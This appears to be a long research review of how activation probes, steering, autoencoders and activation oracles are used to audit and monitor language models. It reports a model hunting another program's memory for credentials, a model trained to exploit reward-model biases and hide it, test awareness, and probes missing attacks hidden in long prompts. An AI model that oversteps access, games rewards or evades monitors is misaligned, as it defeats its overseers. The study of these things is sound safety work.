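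These results come from a search through many candidate directions, and they mainly compare adding each direction with subtracting it, not with adding a random one. However, random disturbance would be unlikely to give positive and negative emotion directions opposite effects. The same pattern also appeared without steering. Positive emotion directions were more active, and negative ones less active, before destructive actions than at similar points where the model stopped to think. Together, these findings are better evidence that the model uses the signals than steering alone would be, although they don't mean the model feels calm or frustrated.

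In one transcript, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials and began searching another running program's memory for them. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing the feature made the search less common, as expected from its label, but so did amplifying it, because the model then more often described the task as unsafe and refused.

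In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic thinks this is because the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and at high strength the representation of wrongness prompts a refusal. A researcher who tried only strong amplification could conclude that the feature prevents misconduct and miss that moderate amplification makes misconduct more likely.

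### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention on a signal may change behaviour by changing something else. Erasing one direction also changes the scores on every direction that is not at right angles to it. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, as the hazard directions in Qwen did, and an activation scores 4 on the first and 3 on the second. Erasing the first lowers the score on the second by 0.5 × 4, from 3 to 1. If the model's behaviour then changes, the second direction may be responsible. Steering has the same problem, because adding to one direction also changes the scores on the others that are not at right angles to it.

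Large edits can damage the model's general abilities, and that damage can be mistaken for a specific effect. A less coherent model may stop carrying out a harmful plan because it can no longer carry out any plan. Anthropic therefore limited the edits it used to suppress test awareness to about a tenth of the average size of a middle-layer activation, roughly the most it could use before unusual outputs became noticeable. But small edits at every layer can add up, because the residual stream carries each one forward.

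Random directions help to separate a specific effect from general disturbance, as long as they have the same size and are applied in the same places. But they can't rule out every misleading result. A large edit might activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that never responds to the signal in normal use. Suppose a direction's score s always lies between −2 and 2 on ordinary inputs, and a later part of the network computes

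u = max(0, s − 5)

Suppose also that the model refuses a request whenever u is above zero. On ordinary inputs u is always zero, so this signal never causes a refusal. Steering by adding 8 to s raises it to between 6 and 10, and the model then refuses every request. A random direction of the same length would probably have no such effect, so the control would seem to confirm that the model uses the signal.

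Copying activations can switch on an unrelated part of the network, and this can change the score. Nadaf's software therefore checks whether the copied activations have produced a combination far from those seen on ordinary inputs. If they have, it treats a large change in the score as suspicious.

In this example, smaller interventions would also show that the pathway is dormant. Erasing the direction sets s to 0, and copying a score from another ordinary run keeps s between −2 and 2. In both cases u stays at zero, and the model's answer doesn't change.

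## Can anyone establish what a signal means?

An intervention can show that a model responds to a direction without showing what the direction represents. Suppose an auditor, someone who examines a model for hidden faults, receives the direction of a probe that predicts wrong answers and has to find out what the direction represents. It might respond to questions about recent events, as in the first section's example, to rare names, or to something people have no word for. The auditor can read the passages on which the direction scores highest, compare it with directions that already have labels, or use a language model to put activations into words. These methods produce descriptions easily, but checking whether a description is right is much harder.

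### Naming a direction from the inputs that excite it

The simplest method needs only the model and a large collection of text. The auditor runs the model on the text, computes the score w·h at every token, and reads the highest-scoring passages. If those passages mention Tokyo, New York and Paris, "city names" is a natural description. A language model can read the passages instead, and researchers often label sparse autoencoder features this way.

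To check a description, researchers give it to a second language model, called a simulator, which predicts the score at each token of other passages. The description's grade is the correlation between the real and predicted scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) graded the published labels of 1,550 sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B. The average correlation was 0.43, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the scores. Part of the shortfall may come from the simulator rather than the labels.

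A high grade would not rule out a confound either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning about this from the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure. If every question about recent events in the collection also contains an unfamiliar name, the explanations "recent events" and "unfamiliar names" will get similar grades. The highest-scoring passages also show only one end of the direction, while a probe uses the whole range of scores.

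The auditor could instead find the sparse autoencoder feature closest to the direction and borrow its label. When Li, Guo and colleagues tried this as a baseline, borrowed labels had an average correlation of 0.34 for unseen features, but only 0.19 for differences between two activations. The lower figure is more relevant here because many predictive directions are differences of means. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained to write descriptions reached 0.45 for unseen features and 0.32 for differences.

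They attribute this partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals, since other models generally described Llama-3.1-8B's activations less well. However, its close relative Llama-3-8B described them about equally well, so having similar activations may matter more than privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They also asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did equally well. Asking a model what one of its directions means is therefore unlikely to settle the question.

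### Asking a second model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As Anthropic describes the method, the auditor copies activations from the target model, adds them to the oracle's activations at placeholder tokens, and asks a question in ordinary language. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as whether a passage expresses a positive sentiment, and on predicting the text before or after the point where an activation was taken.

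Researchers test such tools in auditing games, in which they give a model a secret and see whether an auditor can uncover it. In one game, the model has learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The auditor takes activations at the token that opens the model's reply and asks the oracle for the word. Oracles were the best method or tied for best on three of four auditing tasks, although their training had used only the original model, not the version with the secret. They were not the best method on the fourth task, where prompting alone can get the model to reveal its secret.

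An oracle can also make an inference that the target model never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion from the same clues and report it as the model's own. A question can also prompt an oracle to invent an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented an unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by around 10%.

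The answers also come without a measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that the best-calibrated estimate for free-text answers was the agreement among twenty sampled answers. They tuned this estimate on five secret words they already knew, but an auditor with an unexplained direction may have no known cases to tune on. Agreement can also mislead, because an oracle can give the same wrong answer twenty times.

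### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder does not need a question. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small, rewarding the verbalizer for text that led to a closer match. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

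FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalized the verbalizer for moving far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

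Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

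This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English from another language but the answer had not. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would directly test whether they caused the switching.

The same researchers ran a harder auditing game with an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent, won if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

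Agents with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents did not find significantly more biases with the natural language autoencoder, though, and the output of one trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the fake study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them further.

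The verbalizer in this game began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the fake study. That helps an auditor who only needs to learn that the knowledge exists. But a description that mentions the study may come from those weights rather than from the activation.

### Descriptions that identify an activation but misdescribe it

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that reconstruction quality is the test of whether a description is faithful. Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, which a false description can also contain.

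*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In the original text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the description correctly conveys that the text gives someone's real name, and "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell". Such a description may help the reconstructor but mislead a person.

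Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the original text or contradicted it. Even so, a different language model that read only the descriptions could classify properties of the original text, such as topic or sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a correct statement about the model's processing need not appear in the text.

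Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable in either study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

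The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose that every activation h has length 1, and so does the reconstructor's guess u. If μ is the mean of all the activations that fit a description, then

average of ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2u·μ

The best guess points in the direction of the mean, μ, and leaves an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. If an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), the mean is zero, so the error is 2 without a description. Correctly saying that the activation is horizontal rules out half of the possibilities, but the other two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing. Lek and colleagues' alternative method also rewards text for narrowing down the possible activations, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

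Researchers can reward accuracy directly, at least for claims they can check. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model compare claims with the original text during a short final stage of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method can't correct claims about the model's reasoning that the text neither confirms nor contradicts.

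Descriptions that mention tests are one example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions indicated this. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

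However, Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of benchmark formatting, or of how artificial a prompt looks, could pass the same checks. Putting a signal into words does not remove the confound that affected Devbunova's first probe.

### When reading the text works just as well

Even an accurate description of a model's activations may reveal nothing beyond what could be learned from the text the model was processing. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two earlier methods for describing activations in words. LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and needs no training. The tasks asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a baseline, the researchers gave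 the same language model the text and the question, without any activations.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64% accuracy, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on these tasks therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about the target model beyond its input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for oracles, which may recover the text from the activations and use that text to answer.

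The researchers then trained the target model on facts about invented people that the describing model had not learned. In the version with entirely invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact, from country of origin to favourite board game. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the facts, yet LIT still scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values.

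There is also evidence that descriptions can help a model interpret a text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so the benefit depends on how well the auditor's existing model reads.

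Anthropic's CHIVE evaluation, described in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions help to explain ordinary behaviour. An AI agent found unexpected behaviour and investigated it by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

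The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder on the target's activations.

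None of the tools reliably improved the predictions. Across different settings for Gemma-3-27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every interval included zero. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The tools sometimes supplied useful hints. In the random-number case, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model expected a number between "min" and "max". But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains.

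The autoencoder's text nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. It explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether these tools suggest causes that an auditor would otherwise miss. They took four case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, described the behaviour in each to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the language switching, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor would also still have to find out which guess was right.

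### What separates the successes from the failures

The tools did best when the model knew something that its prompt didn't contain:

| What the auditor had to find | Was it in the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word of a Taboo model | No | Oracles were the best method or tied for best |
| The altered Haiku model's knowledge of reward-model biases | No | Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without training data |
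| A writer's age group, period or native language | Only indirectly | Descriptions helped Qwen3-8B, but Opus 4.8 did better from the text |
| Common facts, such as a country's currency | A reader could supply them from general knowledge | The tools did no better on average than reading the text |
| Whether editing a prompt would change a behaviour | The possible cause was there, but not its effect | The tools gave no advantage |

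Karvonen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how researchers create the secrets. Training a model on a narrow task leaves unusual content in its activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. Subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's makes this content easier to isolate. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this with Taboo models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, and the descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the models. In CHIVE, however, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor had to pick it out from everything else the model was processing.

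The wrong-answer direction is closer to the CHIVE case. A description might mention both recent events and uncertainty without showing which one the direction tracks. One experiment by Bazzani and Mossing suggests that better descriptions may not solve this. They used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of these judgments did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or when they improved the autoencoder in ways that helped on most other tasks. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

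Karvonen and colleagues caution that CHIVE mostly covers simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes, and that representations of more sophisticated behaviour may be clearer. Auditors also often ask what a model believed, which is a different question from what would have changed its actions. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack a comparison with reading the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the tools contributed.

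### What stays without a description

Some of a predictive signal may lie outside anything these tools describe. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a constant b plus a few features, each with a strength f and a direction d, and leaves an error e:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

The probe's score splits in the same way:

w·h = w·b + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

Feature labels can help explain the middle terms but not w·e, which may vary with the outcome even if e is small. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with variance 90 along the first and 10 along the second, and only the second predicts wrong answers. A reconstruction that reproduced the first perfectly and left out the second would have an FVE of 0.9 but contain none of the signal.

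The auditor can check for this by testing how well w·e alone predicts wrong answers. Anthropic has suggested using activation oracles to interpret these errors, though the oracles' answers could include made-up claims like those described above. Natural language autoencoders also leave some variance unexplained. Their FVE is 0.6 to 0.8, so their text misses 20% to 40% of it.

A method may also find words related to a signal but miss information that a probe can read from it. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied models that guide an agent through a grid. They used a lens, a formula that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to write. Direction words were most prominent at layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, but the move the lens rated highest matched the model's current choice only 26.6% of the time, when guessing among the four moves would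 give 25%. The lens was still useful for finding positions where direction words were prominent, and a linear probe at those positions reached 80.0%.

### Flagging unusual activity without explaining it

An auditor can also give up on a description and ask only whether a model's internal activity is unusual. This is mechanistic anomaly detection, a problem that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced. The detector needs activations from inputs on which people trust the model's behaviour, but no examples of bad behaviour. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance D:

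D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely each number in the activations varies and which numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, D² is the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, each measured in standard deviations. For example, a number with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 1 to D² when it is 10 away from its mean, while a number with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 when it is 5 away.

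EleutherAI, a research group, tested this on versions of Mistral 7B that answered accurately when the prompt contained one set of names and followed an unreliable rule when it contained another. The trusted examples were easy questions with accurate answers. The test questions were harder and used names the detector had not seen. A detector using Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.87 across ten sets of questions. Another method, which could also examine the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, averaged 0.94.

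Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on seven of the sets, but its overall average implies an average of about 0.6 on the other three, which covered science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The science set was especially difficult because the answer was "true" for more than 95% of the trusted questions and "false" for more than 95% of the test questions.

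EleutherAI also tried the method on images subtly altered to fool a classifier. It detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but did no better than chance for one designed to resist such attacks.

An auditor who receives an alarm knows which case to investigate but not what triggered it. In one of EleutherAI's question sets, normal answers to hard questions had noticeably different activations from normal answers to easy ones, so harmless novelty can look like an anomaly. Bad behaviour that already occurs in the trusted examples would look normal.

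### What an outside auditor can check

All of these methods require the model's activations, and many also require its weights. An auditor who can use a model only through a company's online service generally receives its text and perhaps some token probabilities, which are not enough to compute the direction's score, run a sparse autoencoder or measure a Mahalanobis distance. Building a natural language autoencoder is harder still, because it starts from copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors just for the main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model.

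Outsiders can test the tools on open models, as Lek and colleagues did, but they can't repeat the readings of Claude Opus 4.6. When Singh and colleagues examined a claim that Claude models can detect changes to their own activations, they used three open models because the model in the original study was not accessible outside Anthropic. Sometimes outsiders can't even reproduce the behaviour. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to users who had asked for odd ones, because its instructions rewarded even numbers. The researchers report that this result does not appear to replicate through the public service.

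An outside auditor can still edit prompts and count how often the behaviour changes, which is how Karvonen and colleagues obtained the correct answers for CHIVE. A full investigation cost them about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. For the wrong-answer direction, the auditor could rewrite questions about recent events as questions about older ones and see whether the model makes fewer mistakes. To test the label "recent events", the auditor also needs to know whether the direction's score changes. The developer could run the auditor's questions and send back the scores without releasing the weights, but the auditor would have to trust that the scores were genuine.

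## Does a signal stay reliable when the model or its use changes?

An auditor who doesn't know what a direction represents can't tell in advance where it will stop predicting. The first section described a probe that responds only to whether a question mentions a recent year. An auditor who knows this can predict that the probe will fail on obscure questions about older events. Without knowing this, the auditor could discover the failure only by testing the probe on such questions.

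A distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Users may write longer prompts or ask about new subjects. The developer may also retrain the model, so that the same prompt produces different activations. Changing a setting can matter too. For example, GPT-OSS's success became harder to predict at higher reasoning effort.

### Does knowing the mechanism help?

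Signals with a known role in the model's computation may remain more reliable after such changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined tasks for which earlier work had found at least part of the mechanism. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether a price lay between two bounds. A probe at the last position of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.955, whether the answer would be right. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, although the model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%.

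Their alternative uses the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. It copies that part from the new question into runs on questions the model has answered correctly, then checks whether the outputs change as they should. This method scored 0.907 before the change of currency and 0.856 after, and it did best on 8 of 10 shifted tests. Using an ordinary probe on the same part of the activations helped less, as its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693.

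In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether their own programs were correct, then used probes to predict whether each verdict was right. They trained the probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the change of language lowered the score of a probe on the full activation from 0.761 to 0.668. The score of a probe on a small part of the activation that controls the verdict fell only from 0.758 to 0.728.

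For gpt-oss-20b, the same approach had no significant advantage. At some layers, copying the part of the activations that controls the verdict from one run into another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on that part did little better than guessing in a new language. Activations can therefore determine a verdict without indicating whether it is right. Knowing which part controls the verdict also didn't keep probes reliable under a larger shift. All of Qwen's probes scored below 0.5 when Campos and colleagues moved them from programming puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries.

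### New subjects and tasks

Most probes have no known mechanism, so the evidence on where they work comes from testing them on many kinds of data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers. They kept the number of training examples fixed and made the training data progressively less like the test data. They measured how much average quality improves after discarding the answers a score rates as least reliable, on a scale where random discarding gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

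These are the results for a small nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, for questions with short answers:

| Training data | Probe | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
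| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The right-hand column stays the same because output probability needs no training. The probe beats it only on familiar data. For long answers, the probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, but output probability was no better than random either.

Design choices that made little difference on familiar data made a large difference on another task. On the training dataset, averaging activations over the answer's tokens scored 0.58, and using only the last token scored 0.57. On a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09. A developer who tested only on the training dataset would have had no reason to prefer averaging.

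When the probes failed, the activations still contained the information, since new probes trained on each dataset did well. The relation between activations and correctness had changed. Stacey and colleagues therefore tried relying less on the probe and more on output probability as an activation's Mahalanobis distance from the training data increased. For short answers, this method performed as well as output probability alone under the larger shifts, so it avoided the probe's failures but did not extend the range in which the probe was useful.

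Some probes transfer to new conditions. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for errors in tracking which items in a prompt belong together. In all six models tested, the probe still outperformed output confidence when the vocabulary or filler text was new or the memory load was heavier. But these were all variations on a single artificial task, so the changes were probably milder than a switch to a different task.

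### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a distribution shift in prompt length. The probes were built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The training prompts were short because training on long ones is expensive, but users can paste in whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before, after or between repositories.

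| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 6, each token of ordinary code scores −2, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 50-token request averages 6 and raises the alarm. If 900,000 tokens of code follow the request, the average drops to −1.9996 and the probe raises no alarm.

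A weighted average, which Kramár and colleagues call an attention probe, learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If 20 important tokens each have 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, they make up 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 2,000 tokens but about 6% in one of 900,000.

A probe that reads only the last token would avoid dilution, but it would depend on the network having carried the relevant information to that position. The last token comes soon after the request in a short training prompt, but hundreds of thousands of tokens of code may separate the two in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues did not test a last-token probe, so how badly it would fail on these prompts is unknown.

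Taking the highest score solves the dilution problem, since extra harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. They can raise it, though. If each token independently has a one in ten million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance for a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

This is 0.01% for 1,000 tokens and about 8.6% for 900,000. For further tests, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A single odd token then has less influence, while a harmful passage still stands out.

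Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as training it on short ones but cost 22 times as much. An automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code also found good designs, although the search used some long prompts to choose between candidates.

The selected probe succeeded on long prompts but missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns of conversation. The training data contained only 41 examples of such attacks, and redesigning the probe to handle long prompts did not address that shortage.

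Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with a slower classifier, a Gemini model prompted to judge whether a request was harmful. The combined system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

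This arrangement helps when the probe is uncertain, but a shift can also make a probe confidently wrong. In the dilution example, the long attack scores almost exactly the same as harmless code. If the system accepts ordinary code without running the slower classifier, it will accept the attack without running it too.

### How much varied training data a probe needs

Developers can try to prevent such failures by training on more kinds of data. The amount of data they need depends on the property they want to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained three kinds of probe to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The training sets contained 10 to 590 conversations written by language models, whose instructions described the kinds of conversation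 in the tests.

Cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, the drop was 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model had written the conversations.

Within a single kind of conversation, instruction-following was no harder for probes to learn to detect than the other two properties. For each property, about 7 to 11 examples of one kind were typically enough for half of the possible improvement on that kind. But training on one kind helped less with other kinds for instruction-following, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on the others, than for high-stakes conversations, where it had 0.98. An example of an unjustified refusal does little to help a probe detect replies that ignore a newly supplied document, even though both are failures to follow instructions.

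Checkervarty gives a rule for estimating the extra data needed. If a property covers K kinds of conversation and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the others, the mixed training set must be larger than a set of one kind by a factor of roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the examples transfer perfectly, T and R are both 1. If they don't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R is K, so every kind needs its own full set of examples. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets when the examples were real conversations, and on 8 of 13 when they were synthetic.

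The rule works only if someone can list the kinds of conversation in advance, because more data of the wrong kinds doesn't make up for missing ones. When Checkervarty gave the writing models only a definition of the property and one example, probes for following instructions averaged only 0.71, even with 590 conversations. With one writing model, the probes got worse as the training set grew beyond 80 conversations.

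Small training sets are also risky because probes may learn shortcuts that are specific to those sets. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a model has been exposed to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. When the probes were trained on few examples, their scores on the training data rose quickly while their scores on strictly separate data lagged behind, which suggests that they were using such shortcuts. The gap narrowed as the training set grew.

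### When the developer updates the model

A monitor can also fail when its inputs stay the same but the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. Three of the four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and the fourth to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

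Five of the twelve kinds of update were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Three kept the added weights separate, three merged the same weights into the model, and one, QLoRA, trained them on a quantized model.

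This gave 2,520 comparisons across six layers and five versions of each probe, excluding three kinds of quantization unavailable for Gemma. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Comparisons | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
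| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it seems to preserve most of the relevant activations too. The difference between the results for the two methods is large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages are less certain than this many comparisons would usually make them, because all 1,680 fine-tuning comparisons come from 14 updated models, six of which are merged copies of six others.

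The rate of large drops also varied by monitor: 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the monitor that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information, which may have altered the activations that the personal-information monitor used. But fine-tuning on safety and refusals did little damage to the unsafe-request monitor, so retraining a behaviour does not always break a related monitor.

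### The information stays but the direction moves

Duan trained new probes on the updated models to find out whether the information had disappeared. Across 42 cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Most of the information was still there, but the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

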